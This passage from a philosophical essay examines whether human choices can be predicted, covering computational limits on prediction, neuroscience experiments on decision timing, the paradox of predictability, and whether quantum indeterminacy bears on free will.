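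The argument also gives each decider unlimited time, but real decisions usually have deadlines. Lloyd therefore adds a deadline of *T* steps, which may be longer for longer programs and questions, and counts a failure to answer by then as No. A general predictor can now simply run the decider up to the deadline and report the result. To determine whether another predictor could always report sooner, Lloyd uses a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns introduced in 1965.

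Imagine a table with a row for every decider and a column for every question, where each entry is the answer at the deadline. Here is an invented top corner of it, with the output of a new reversing program added underneath:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | No |
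| Decider 4 | No | Yes | No | **No** |
| Reversing program | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The reversing program outputs the opposite of each entry on the diagonal, shown in bold. So it differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and so on for every decider.

Suppose the predictor could always fill in an entry before the deadline. The reversing program only has to call the predictor and swap the answer, so it would meet the deadline too and have its own row in the table. Let that be row 57 again. The entry in row 57, column 57 is then the reversing program's answer to question 57. But the program is built to give the opposite of that entry, and no entry can be its own opposite. So the reversing program must still be running when the deadline passes, because the predictor inside it has not yet finished.

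So any general method for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the time the deciders are allowed. (Copying the question costs the reversing program a few steps of its own, so strictly the proof rules out a predictor that always finishes with a small margin to spare. A useful forecast needs a margin anyway.)

### From all deciders to one choice

Lloyd concludes from these theorems that anyone who wishes to predict our decisions must put in "on average" at least as much computational effort as we do. But the second theorem shows only that a general method must sometimes take longer. It gives one slow case for each method, which is not enough to determine an average.

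Anyone who has followed the proof can immediately predict even decider 57's answer to question 57, because it runs out of time and silence counts as No. They could patch the predictor to report No for that entry. The patched predictor would then have a reversing program of its own, perhaps at number 912, and would be too slow there. The fact that every predictor is too slow on some decision does not imply that they are all too slow on the same one.

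For any single decision, some program outputs the result faster than the person makes it. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for producing one fixed result is always one that prints it. When a diner chooses between the fish and the risotto, either the program that prints "fish" or the program that prints "risotto" is correct, and both finish immediately.

The obvious reply is that the forecaster's whole job is to find out which of the two programs to run. That is fair, and complexity theory can add to it. Zwirn and Delahaye review a theorem that some functions can be computed in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in about *n*² steps. So there are single deciders whose answers no method can produce much faster than a certain rate, even a method written for that decider alone. If the diner were a decider of this kind, she herself would be hard to predict quickly, and not just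 the class of all deciders. But the theorem concerns a decider's answers to an endless series of ever longer questions. A person meets a finite number of menus, and nobody has shown that a human brain is such a decider.

Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, find it extremely hard to imagine how a universal computer could reproduce another program's output without simulating it step by step, except perhaps in rare cases. If this conjecture is right, predictive shortcuts are rare, which would make it easier to argue from the claim that some deciders have none to the claim that a particular decider has none. They pursue the conjecture to ask whether an agent is the source of its actions, and they think speed is irrelevant to that question.

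Speed also depends on the machine. Lloyd measures time in computational steps, but a forecaster who wants to be early cares about seconds. A chess program that searches for an hour will give the same move in six minutes on a computer ten times as fast, after performing the same steps. Lloyd imagines a simulation of a brain that runs faster than the brain and reaches the brain's decision first, and he says that being shown the result would be demoralising.

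His theorem does not exclude this. The proof works only if the reversing program is itself one of the deciders, with its own row in the table. Suppose the predictor runs on hardware ten times as fast as any decider's. A reversing program on the deciders' slower hardware would need ten times as long to do the predictor's work, so it could miss the deadline, and the table would record No. The predictor could have correctly reported that No in time, so there is no contradiction. The theorem limits predictors that run on the same kind of machine as the deciders they predict.

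A diner predicting her own choice has no faster brain on which to simulate her own, so the right comparison is between predicting and deciding on the same brain. Lloyd shows that a decider able to simulate any other, itself included, cannot always answer questions about its own decisions within the time it takes to make them. For outside forecasters the difficulty is practical, since Lloyd says that simulating a human decider was beyond the most powerful supercomputers of the time. The illusion view can therefore keep a limited version of its second step, in which the diner cannot in general predict her choice before she makes it by simulating herself, and nobody else has a machine that can simulate her.

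Both claims concern exact simulation, but a forecaster can predict a decision without simulating it exactly. Lloyd's wife predicted his lunch for years without simulating his neurons. Lloyd acknowledges that better algorithms can keep lowering the failure rate, although any given one must fail some of the time. He also cites a result of Cristian Calude and Michael Stay that programs which run for a very long time and then stop are, in a sense, rare, which suggests that the halting problem may seldom matter in practice. None of these theorems sets a minimum error rate for forecasts of human beings, so one has to test forecasters to find out how often they are wrong.

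### How well people's choices can be forecast

The best-known experiments used brain recordings. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked volunteers to flick a wrist whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a spot moving round a clock face when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow electrical change that builds up before voluntary movements. It began roughly a third to half a second before the time the volunteers reported for the urge. Libet concluded that the brain had started the movement before the person consciously decided to move.

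Libet's group found that the readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity, starts before people report an urge to move, but this falls far short of predicting a movement. The signal is so faint that the group could see it only by averaging recordings of many movements, aligned to the moment each movement happened. Such an average cannot show how often the same build-up occurs without a movement. Jeff Miller and Judy Trevena tested this in 2010 by playing a tone and asking people to decide whether to tap a key. The signal was the same whether or not they tapped. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard objected that decisions prompted by a tone may use a different brain circuit from the spontaneous ones Libet studied. The reported time of the urge is also doubtful, because William Banks and Eve Isham found in 2009 that a tone sounding after a button press changed when people said they had decided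 to press it.

In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues scanned the brains of twelve volunteers as they pressed a button with the left or right hand whenever they liked. The researchers trained a program to recognise patterns of brain activity that came before left and right presses. The program could then predict which hand a person would use with about 60 per cent accuracy, up to ten seconds before the person reported having decided.

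Predicting a choice ten seconds ahead is striking, but guessing would have been right half the time. A forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time removes only about 3 per cent of the uncertainty about an evenly balanced choice, by the usual mathematical measure of information. Similar accuracy is possible without a brain scanner. People who try to press buttons at random fall into habits, such as switching hands too often, and Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a program given only a person's earlier presses could predict the next one about as accurately.

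Recordings from inside the brain give more accurate predictions over shorter intervals. In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues published recordings from single neurons in patients who had electrodes implanted as part of their treatment for epilepsy. Using signals from 256 neurons, they could predict a finger movement with more than 80 per cent accuracy 0.7 seconds before the time the patient gave for deciding to make it.

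In all these experiments, people had no reason to prefer one hand or one moment to another. The diner has reasons, and anyone who knows a person's reasons can predict their choices more easily. In one of the broadest tests of forecasting from behaviour alone, published in *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. They then tested it on people whose choices it had not been trained on. Given a description of the task and what a person had done so far, Centaur assigned probabilities to the person's next choice. In almost every experiment, it predicted better than the models psychologists had designed for that kind of task.

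Centaur's average score was equivalent to giving the option a person chose a probability of about 64 per cent, against about 57 per cent for the psychologists' models. The experiments offered different numbers of options, so no single figure for chance applies to all of them. Still, Centaur clearly had some ability to predict people's choices without any information about their brains, though its predictions were far from certain.

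These results count against any claim that forecasting a person takes at least as much work as being that person. Nobody can yet foresee many individual choices, but the experiments don't support the illusion view's explanation that the computation is too difficult. A scanner averages over many thousands of neurons at each point in its image, and Centaur had no information about the people it forecast beyond what they had done in a single experiment. Both forecasters lacked most of the information that a simulation would need, so their mistakes cannot show how hard the computation would be for someone who had it.

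## Whether an agent can be told its own choice in advance

Suppose a machine can simulate the diner faster than she thinks and has all the information it needs. It calculates that she will order the risotto, and its owner tells her so. She can still order the fish to prove him wrong. A faster machine would not help, because the forecast becomes one of the causes of her order once she hears it.

### A device that does the opposite

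The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that this kind of contrariness makes human behaviour essentially unpredictable. Philosophers now call the puzzle the paradox of predictability, and it also arises with a simple device in place of a human. Rummens and Cuypers (2010), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce it to two equations. A forecaster must print a forecast *P*, either 0 or 1, of the device's later output *A*. The device reads the forecast and outputs the other number, so *A* = not-*P*. The forecast is correct if *P* = *A*. Together these equations give *P* = not-*P*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

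| Forecast shown to the device | Output | Forecast that would have been correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The device is deterministic, and anyone who sees the forecast it receives can predict its output. Suppose the forecaster prints 0 whenever the equations have no solution. Then the forecaster will print 0 and the device will output 1, and everyone, including the forecaster, can know this beforehand. But the forecaster cannot print the correct answer, because printing 1 would make the device output 0.

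The forecaster can avoid this problem by showing the device a 0, writing 1 on a second slip of paper and sealing that slip in an envelope. When someone opens the envelope after the device has acted, the forecast is correct. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács gives a human example in which someone predicts that Jacob will vote for the Democrats and mails him the prediction, which he reads only after voting.

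Some of Scriven's critics treated the paradox as a race. The forecaster secretly works out how the device will react to a first forecast and revises it, the device reacts to the revised forecast, and whichever calculates faster wins. Rummens and Cuypers rule this out by fixing the time of the forecast. A forecaster who could wait until the device had no time left to react would hardly be predicting anything. If the forecast is due at 11:59 and the device acts at noon, the device has a minute to read one digit and swap it, however fast the forecaster is.

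In Scriven's own version, the person has the same information and powers of calculation as the forecaster, so she works out the forecast without being told it and does the opposite. Keeping the forecast in a sealed envelope is therefore effective only if the chooser cannot work it out before she acts.

### MacKay's argument

A forecast can affect what it predicts and still be correct. If a device copies the forecast it reads, every forecast is right. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay gave a less trivial case in *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), a talk restating the argument of his paper "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (*Mind*, 1960). He imagines a scientist who can observe everything in your brain and who hands you a written description of it. If the description says how fast you are breathing, reading it may excite you and change the rate, but the scientist can allow for that.

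For example, suppose you would breathe 12 times a minute if left alone, and that being told any figure raises your rate by a fifth of that figure. If the scientist tells you 12, you will breathe 14.4 times a minute. If he tells you 15, you will breathe 15 times. He can find a figure that stays correct after you hear it because your response changes gradually as the figure changes. The contrary device has only two outputs and always gives the one that was not forecast. If it instead had a dial, which it set to one minus any forecast between 0 and 1, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

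MacKay thinks the scientist cannot make this allowance for the part of your brain that takes in the description. To be accurate, the description would have to show that part as it will be after you have believed it, but you have not believed it yet. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, replies that a powerful enough calculation might find a description that becomes accurate once you accept it. Even if he is right, a more careful version of MacKay's claim survives, which is that no complete description of your brain is one you would be right to accept whether or not you accepted it:

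| The description fits | If you do not accept it | If you accept it |
|---|---|---|
| your brain without the belief | Correct | Incorrect |
| your brain with the belief | Incorrect | Correct |

Accepting a complete description of your brain changes your brain, so the same description cannot be accurate both before and after you accept it. MacKay concludes that your choice is "logically indeterminate" for you until you make it. You would be right to believe that you have a decision to make, that nobody will make it unless you do, and that you had better get on with it. His argument does not require a physical gap in the chain of causes. MacKay, a Christian, told a Christian audience not to hope that science would fail to explain the brain mechanically.

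MacKay's argument works for complete descriptions of a brain, but a forecast of what someone will order describes much less. Telling a diner that she will order the risotto changes her brain but not necessarily her order. If she would order it whether or not she believed the forecast, she would be right to believe it. So MacKay's conclusion holds only for choices that depend on whether the chooser believes the forecast.

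MacKay also claims that the scientist's description is not true, because anyone, including the agent, would be right to believe a truth. After the talk, a Major Hume raised a difficult case. A physiologist calculates that a man will choose prunes, out of contrariness, if told he will choose porridge. The physiologist privately writes down "prunes" and tells the man "porridge". MacKay answered that the private prediction would lose its validity if the physiologist offered it to the man. That is correct, but the physiologist never offers it, and the man does choose prunes.

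P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans objected to MacKay's argument in 1970 that a computer could also defy forecasts. MacKay had already told Hume that a program could reproduce the logic of the situation, but that computers handle only tokens of beliefs, so nothing is true or false for them. In 1971 he replied to several critics. According to Rummens and Cuypers, his position required a true prediction to remain true whether or not the person heard and believed it. Evans and Landsberg answered in 1972 that this standard of truth assumes what MacKay needs to prove. The standard is certainly too strict. A waiter may be right that a diner has not thought about elephants all evening, even though the claim would become false if she heard and believed it.

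### Predicting oneself

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no calculating machine can fully predict its own future, even in a world that follows classical physics. One of his arguments was that the machine would have to predict the effects of its prediction, then the effects of that prediction, and so on. Another used Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper inferred from this that a machine cannot foresee whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information.

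If Popper is right, machines that study each other have the same difficulty. Once one has learned enough about the other, its behaviour depends on the other's, and neither can predict the other without predicting itself. A successful predictor would have to stay outside what Popper calls the society of predictors.

Neither argument is secure. Rummens and Cuypers answer the one from Gödel by imagining a machine that returns an error message to any mathematical question, so its reply to Popper's question is easy to predict. Fink answers the other by solving for a forecast that already includes its own effects. The contrary device is better evidence for a limit on prediction because no such forecast exists for it. But it does not support Popper's further conclusion that even classical physics is indeterministic, since the device follows a fixed rule.

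Takács tries to show that self-prediction fails for people too. In his example, Peter's brain is deterministic, and a computer uses the laws of nature and the state of his brain to calculate what he will decide. The computer displays the result, and reading it changes Peter's brain, so the first calculation is out of date and a new one is needed. However, a change in his brain does not always change his decision. Also, a correct deduction of what Peter will do must cover everything that will affect him, including the display and his reaction to it. If the first calculation left these out, it was already incorrect before he read the result.

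Alvin Goldman argued in 1968 that a person might read his own "book of life", a complete and correct account of everything he will ever do, without making any of it false. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book is possible in some deterministic worlds, but determinism does not guarantee that every passage would remain true after he had read it. They call the book a quirky exception with no philosophical significance for the problem, which seems too dismissive. Someone who reads that he is about to finish his tea, and has no objection, will probably finish it. Goldman's example shows that a person can sometimes know his own future choice, but not when he is set on doing the opposite of what he reads.

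### Forecasters inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers argue that the paradox arises because the forecaster is part of the universe it predicts. In a deterministic universe, the initial state fixes both the printed forecast *P* and the device's output *A*. An observer outside the universe could calculate both and set a private forecast, *P*\*, equal to *A*. This gives three equations in three unknowns, which always have a solution. A forecaster inside the universe has to make *P* itself equal *A*, although the initial state already fixes both. This gives three equations in only two unknowns, which may have no solution. Astronomers are also inside the universe, but they can predict Jupiter's orbit because their calculations have no noticeable effect on it.

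Takács reports an objection by Victor Gijsbers, who argues that even an observer outside the device may be unable to predict it. The observer must reach the forecast by some method, and if the device can run the same method, it can do the opposite of what is forecast, like the reversing program in Lloyd's proof. Takács infers that nobody could predict any deterministic system, however much they knew. This goes too far, because such proofs show only that each method fails on some system. People routinely predict thermostats, for example, which do not respond to forecasts.

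Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks whether anything inside the universe could have the knowledge Laplace imagined. In Newton's physics, a forecaster cannot deduce what happens next from a list of past events without also knowing that the list is complete, because some further body could exert a force. In relativity, anything happening now within about 18 million kilometres of the restaurant could affect the diner a minute from now, because light covers that distance in a minute, but a forecaster at her table cannot yet have received any signal from it. These limits explain why determinism does not imply that a perfect forecaster could exist and confront the device. However, remote influences hardly matter to someone choosing a dish, and the device would defeat its forecaster even without them.

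Ismael's point that a forecast can also make itself true matters more for the diner. If someone asks a machine what answer is about to appear on its screen, whatever it displays will be right. Ismael thinks decisions are like this. The waiter needs evidence to guess what the diner will decide, but the diner cannot get the answer wrong, because whatever she decides is the answer. She may still fail to carry out her decision.

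Ismael therefore thinks our ability to overrule forecasts is a better candidate than Lloyd's theorems to explain why we think we are free, and also to capture the sense in which we are. If the diner could simulate her own decision quickly, she would know the result while she was still deciding, and she could overrule it. Solving the halting problem would not change that.

### Whether the paradox shows that we are free

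Doyle (2022) argues in *Free Will, Temporal Asymmetry, and Computational Undecidability* that it makes no sense to ask whether someone can do otherwise than she will do, because when she chooses there is no action yet for her to depart from, only expectations of what she will do. Doyle concludes that the ability to do otherwise must be the ability to surprise the best-informed forecaster imaginable, Laplace's demon. He then argues that people have this ability because they can think about themselves, can deny what they have just thought, and have a practically unlimited number of possible mental states. According to Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues, these three features underlie undecidable behaviour.

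But whether the past and the laws of nature leave both the fish and the risotto possible does not depend on what anyone expects. If determinism is true, they do not leave both possible, even if the agent could surprise a demon trying to predict the choice.

It is also doubtful that the diner could surprise the demon. Undecidability, like Lloyd's first theorem, applies only when there is no time limit. The diner orders within a few minutes, so a demon with unlimited computing power could simulate those minutes and read off the order. Doyle also counts the brain as "functionally infinite" because nobody could use up its possible states in a lifetime. By that standard an ordinary laptop would qualify too, since it can process its own programs as data and reverse an answer. Doyle admits that his argument is informal, because nobody has an algorithm that accurately represents a human being.

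Takács more modestly concludes that the paradox removes an obstacle to free will without proving that we have it. She equates free actions with actions that no predictor could calculate in advance. But an action does not seem to need to be unpredictable to be free. Rummens and Cuypers imagine someone predicting that you will help your neighbour mend a shed tomorrow. If you see no good reason not to help, the prediction does not make your choice any less free. Unpredictability is not sufficient for freedom either, since a box that outputs 1 when it reads a forecast of 0, and 0 when it reads a forecast of 1, makes every forecast it reads wrong.

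Syrakos (2024) argues in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* that the paradox is irrelevant to the free will debate. This is right as far as determinism is concerned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, determinism alarms people because it means that the distant past and the laws fix their every move, whether or not any demon can predict those moves.

Rummens and Cuypers think the paradox still offers compatibilists something useful, which they call "take-it-or-leave-it control". A person may accept one forecast about herself and defy another because she learns that the forecaster is using it to manipulate her, or that it relies on an urge she does not want to act on. She could do this in a deterministic world, and unlike the box, she would be responding to reasons. But the part a compatibilist would value is her responsiveness to reasons, and she would have that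 even if nobody ever made a forecast about her.

The paradox leaves open that someone else could compute the diner's choice, which the second step of the illusion view denies. If Lloyd's wife had written "chile rellenos" on a napkin and kept it folded, she would have been right, but if she had read it out, he might have ordered something else to tease her. The limit applies to the chooser, because a diner who is open to changing her mind in response to a forecast cannot treat it as a settled fact when its truth depends on how she responds. She can settle it only by deciding. More information or a faster brain would not change this, nor would it matter if the state of the world in 1900 had already fixed both the forecast she hears and her order.

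## What quantum indeterminacy adds

The limits on prediction from Lloyd's theorems and the contrary device do not depend on chance, and real chance would add another. If the diner's order were a matter of quantum chance, like the decay of a radium atom, even Laplace's demon could work out only how likely she was to choose the risotto.

In the late 1920s, the astronomer Arthur Eddington argued that physics no longer gave anyone a reason to deny free will, because it had given up strict determinism. But quantum chance is evident in single atoms and photons, and a decision involves an enormous number of them. When a great many chance events happen together, their average hardly varies, which is why we can predict how much of a gram of radium will decay in a given time. For quantum chance to affect a decision, one tiny event would have to control a large one.

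In 1931 the physicist Arthur Compton described a device that would amplify a single quantum event into a large-scale effect. A beam of light, so faint that its photons arrive one at a time, falls on two photocells, and quantum theory gives only the odds of which cell the next photon will strike. If it strikes one cell, an amplifier sets off a stick of dynamite, and if it strikes the other, a switch opens and the dynamite doesn't explode. Compton thought the nervous system might amplify small events in a similar way. Alan Turing had much the same idea in a 1932 letter, which Scott Aaronson quotes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Turing suggested that the will acts on the atoms in some part of the brain, and that "the rest of the body acts so as to amplify this".

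Later versions of the idea replace Compton's circuit with chaos. In the multiply-by-ten example, the thirtieth digit of the starting number becomes the first after twenty-nine steps. If a quantum event set that digit, it would determine where the number ended up. A more precise measurement beforehand would not help the forecaster, because the thirtieth digit would not exist yet.

The combined claim is that quantum events set the brain's starting conditions and the brain's complexity magnifies their effects into a choice. According to *Neural Unpredictability, the Interpretation of Quantum Theory, and the Mind-Body Problem*, the timing of each neuron's firing depends on the timing of many others, so a small uncertainty in one can quickly spread to the whole pattern. Aaronson describes a possible chain of events in which an electron absorbs a photon, slightly changing the paths of a few molecules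 near a sodium channel, one of the gates in a neuron's membrane that control its firing. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and other neurons fire in turn.

### The randomness objection

Suppose all this is true of the diner, and a channel happened to open and tipped her towards the risotto. Neither she nor anyone else did anything to open it. If determinism threatens her freedom because her order follows from events before her birth, it is hard to see how she would be freer if it followed from a chance event instead, since an act that depends on chance seems no more her own than a determined one. Lloyd agrees that chance adds no freedom.

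Van Inwagen illustrates the objection by imagining that God returns the universe a thousand times to exactly its state one minute before the diner orders. If the odds are even, she orders fish in about five hundred replays and risotto in the rest. She starts each replay with the same tastes, memories and thoughts, so nothing about her explains why she orders fish in one and risotto in another.

One might reply that the will settles the outcome of the quantum event. Eddington saw the problem with this by 1939. If the outcome is pure chance, the will does not settle it, and if the will does settle it, the odds that quantum theory gives are wrong.

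Mark Balaguer accepts that the outcomes of some choices are a matter of probability, but denies that this takes the choice away from the agent. His libertarian account, set out in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom* (2025), concerns what he calls torn decisions, in which two or more options seem to the agent equally good and better than the rest, and she chooses without having resolved the tie. She might be torn between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, or over whether to take a job she would love in a city she hates. Balaguer is content for other decisions to be determined, since nobody should want chance to interfere when one option is plainly best.

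A torn decision can be undetermined in just one respect. The agent's reasons may determine that she will choose now, that she will choose between chocolate and vanilla, and that the odds are even. Balaguer hypothesizes that in some torn decisions, nothing determines which of the two she picks.

Balaguer considers two ways in which quantum events could be involved. They might happen first and cause the decision, as in the story of the channel, or they might be parts of the decision, which is a large event made up of many neural ones. He argues that only the second fits his hypothesis, because if earlier events had caused her to pick chocolate, the matter would not have been open at the moment of choice. The second also answers the objection that the quantum events settled the outcome and she did not. When a baseball breaks a window, it is true both that the ball broke it and that the ball's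 particles did. Similarly, if the quantum events that settled the matter make up her decision, then her decision settled it.

This answers the objection that chance happens to the diner before she chooses, but it is a weaker answer to the replays. In each replay she decides what to order, yet nothing about her explains why her orders differ. Balaguer thinks we should not want such an explanation when her reasons favour neither dish. On his view, any further cause, such as a habit she is unaware of, would lie outside her conscious reasons and leave her with less control. Whether he is right depends on whether controlling a choice between two options requires something about the agent to explain why she took the one she did. If it does, she does not control a torn decision with even odds, even though it happens in her head.

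Balaguer thinks we have no good reason to accept or reject the hypothesis that some torn decisions are undetermined. He calls it an open empirical question and does not claim that people have this freedom.

### Quantum states in a warm brain

The physicist Max Tegmark made the best-known calculation used to argue against quantum effects in thought. He was responding to Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's proposal that the brain works as a quantum computer. A quantum computer relies on superpositions, states in which a particle is neither definitely here nor definitely there, and must preserve them while it computes. When a particle in such a state bumps into something, the collision leaves a trace of where the particle is. In this process, called decoherence, the superposition is lost for all practical purposes and only ordinary probabilities remain.

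In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), Tegmark estimates how long a neuron could remain in a superposition of firing and resting. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in the superposition each ion would be in two places at once, about ten nanometres apart on opposite sides of the membrane. A collision with a water molecule fixes an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, which is precise enough to destroy the superposition. A single ion's superposition would last roughly 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A collision with any of the million ions would end the neuron's superposition, so that would last only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

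Tegmark also calculated a time for microtubules, the hollow protein tubes inside cells where Penrose and Hameroff locate the quantum computing. His estimates compare with the speed of brain processes as follows:

| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a firing and a resting neuron | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Superposition in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| Firing of a neuron | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
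| Speech, thought and movement | 10⁻² to 1 |

Later critics have mostly not disputed Tegmark's figures for neurons. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski recalculated the decoherence time in microtubules for the model that Penrose and Hameroff actually hold, and got between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They accepted Tegmark's result for neurons, as *Quantum Models of Mind* notes. A sceptical review, *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), agrees with Tegmark and points out that quantum computers need shielding and strong cooling to prevent decoherence.

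The most recent challenge is to Tegmark's assumption that each jolt from the surroundings is independent of the one before, since real surroundings have a brief memory. Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, derives a formula in which the decoherence time is the square root of the product of Tegmark's time and the length of that memory. The formula cannot hold for every memory length, because it gives zero when the memory vanishes, whereas Dewan says it gives Tegmark's time. Even if the formula is taken at face value, it does little to support a role for quantum effects in the brain. In the fluid of a neuron, the memory lasts at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which gives a decoherence time of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds. Dewan concludes that superpositions of neurons remain irrelevant to the brain's workings, but leaves open whether the same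 is true of microtubules. With Tegmark's figure for microtubules, even a memory of a nanosecond would give a decoherence time of only 10⁻¹¹ seconds.

Tegmark's figures rule out a brain in a lasting superposition of two decisions, but they do not rule out Compton's amplifier, in which a tiny undetermined event tips a neuron into firing. The amplifier does not need a lasting superposition. Decoherence destroys the superposition, but on the standard reading it does not make the outcome determined. Tegmark himself says that some apparent randomness remains, and that a simulation of the brain could reproduce it with a random number generator. Balaguer (2009) makes the same point about free will in *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*.

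It is harder to say whether such events occur in the brain. Neuroscientists routinely describe neurons with probabilities. For example, a signal that reaches the end of a neuron sometimes fails to release the chemical that would pass it on. But neuroscientists can use probabilities without assuming that real chance is involved. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Balaguer that nobody yet knew how much of this noise comes from magnified quantum fluctuations and how much from the ordinary jostling of molecules.

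That jostling may itself have a quantum origin. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, treat molecules as billiard balls and calculate how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty makes it unclear which ball will be hit next. In a game of billiards, the smallest uncertainty that quantum theory allows is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Each collision multiplies it by about seventy, so after eight collisions it is about three centimetres, the radius of a ball. For water at body temperature, it takes less than one collision. If they are right, the random motion of water molecules that drives the noise in neurons is quantum in origin, and so is the noise.

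Albrecht and Phillips also argue that a coin toss is a quantum event, since neural noise makes the timing of the hand uncertain by about a thousandth of a second. This is less convincing, because they assume the coin spins more than 600 times a second. A real toss is more like a few dozen turns a second, and at that speed the same error would shift the coin by only a few hundredths of a turn. So noise that is quantum in origin can still have little effect on later events.

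### Whether noise reaches behaviour

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky denies that quantum chance has much effect on behaviour. In *Determined* (2023), he accepts that quantum events are undetermined. But according to Mitchell's *Undetermined* (2025), Sapolsky argues that so many of these events happen at once that their effects cancel out, and that the warm, wet brain overwhelms any that remain.

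Quantum randomness does wash out where many independent events simply add up. If each of a million ions has an even chance of crossing a membrane, the total will typically vary by about a tenth of one per cent. However, a variation that small can determine whether a neuron fires if it is very close to its threshold. Balaguer adds that physicists' measuring devices turn single quantum events into visible ones, so washing out does not always happen. Whether the brain is more likely to average out quantum events or amplify them is a question for experiment.

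Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, thinks that noise in the brain makes a difference. Experimenters have found that the brain's components are noisy, so the same input to the same brain could have several outcomes. Mitchell says there is no evidence for Sapolsky's claim that a person's beliefs, desires and circumstances always lead to a single action. He thinks these influence a decision but leave the person to make it. Similarly, laws and precedents do not fix the right sentence for every crime, so a judge has to weigh each case.

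Mitchell goes too far when he says that cognition could be deterministic only if the physics beneath it were completely deterministic. Heat constantly jostles the electrons in a computer's circuits, yet a chess program makes the same moves every time, because engineers keep the voltages for 0 and 1 so far apart that the jostling almost never turns one into the other. The brain may likewise make some decisions reliably despite noise in its parts, but not others.

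Sapolsky (2025), in *In defense of our lives as biological machines*, replies that random neural activity is less random than it looks, because the nervous system regulates when it occurs. He compares finding free will in it to crediting a drama student with free will when a teacher has set the terms of an improvisation. Mitchell likewise argues in his book *Free Agents* (2023) that organisms use noise, for example to explore new options, but he and Sapolsky disagree about whether that leaves anything up to the person.

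Noise in the brain supports Mitchell's defence of free will less than it seems to. It may leave several actions possible, but on his account the person's judgement selects one, and a compatibilist would value that judgement just as much in a deterministic brain. Sapolsky's deeper objection is that nobody chose the history that shaped their judgement, and this would apply with or without noise.

Sapolsky also makes two mistakes about the positions he argues against. He says that chaos leaves "multiple possible futures", but a deterministic system has only one future, however chaotic it is. According to him, Balaguer agrees that quantum indeterminacy cannot explain a free choice, but Balaguer rejects only the idea that a conscious agent harnesses quantum events from outside. Balaguer's own hypothesis is that these events are parts of the choice.

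### Unpredictability without odds

The randomness objection assumes that whatever is not determined is random. Aaronson accepts the objection for randomness with known odds. Basing its choices on the decay of radioactive atoms would not make a robot free, and nobody could tell if someone replaced the atoms with a pseudorandom program, which is deterministic but produces output that looks random. But he thinks an event could be neither determined nor random with known odds.

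The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot reliably assign any. Someone drawing from an urn of fifty red and fifty black balls faces a risk, but if a stranger filled the urn, they may have no sound basis for assigning odds. Aaronson calls the second kind Knightian uncertainty and asks whether human choices could be subject to it as a matter of physics, however much a forecaster learned. He calls this kind of unpredictability "Knightian freedom".

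Ordinary quantum chance does not qualify, because physicists know the odds of a radium atom's decay very precisely. Aaronson's argument begins with the no-cloning theorem, which says that no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Take a photon whose polarisation can be horizontal (H), vertical (V) or a diagonal combination of the two, written (H + V)/√2. Suppose a machine copies both basic states correctly, turning H into HH and V into VV. Quantum theory requires the machine to treat a combination as the sum of its parts, so it must turn the diagonal photon into (HH + VV)/√2. Two true copies would be

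(H + V)/√2 × (H + V)/√2 = (HH + HV + VH + VV)/2.

These are different states. The machine's two photons would always agree when tested for H or V, whereas two diagonal photons would disagree half the time. So a machine that copies H and V cannot also copy diagonal photons.

If a person's choices depended on quantum states in her brain, the no-cloning theorem would prevent anyone from making an exact copy of her and watching what it did. But if they depended only on larger features, such as the strengths of the connections between neurons, the theorem would not prevent prediction, because a forecaster could record those features without disturbing them.

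Even if a brain could not be copied, the probabilities of its behavior might still be known. A physicist who prepares a photon in the diagonal state knows that it will test as horizontally polarized half the time, although nobody who received the photon could copy it. Aaronson therefore needs quantum states whose history nobody could know. He calls them freebits, which are quantum bits that remain subject to Knightian uncertainty even given every recorded fact about the past. They would have to have survived undisturbed since the beginning of the universe, because any earlier interaction that left a record would have given a forecaster a basis for calculating the odds.

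The brain would then magnify freebits as it is thought to magnify other small events. This gives Aaronson an unusual reply to the argument that the distant past fixes our choices. The universe's first state might include details that left no trace until someone's choice revealed them, and we could then say that the choice settles those details as much as they settle it. He credits versions of this idea to Carl Hoefer, Cristi Stoica and Turing. Nobody could change a recorded event this way, because the choice would settle only details that had left no record.

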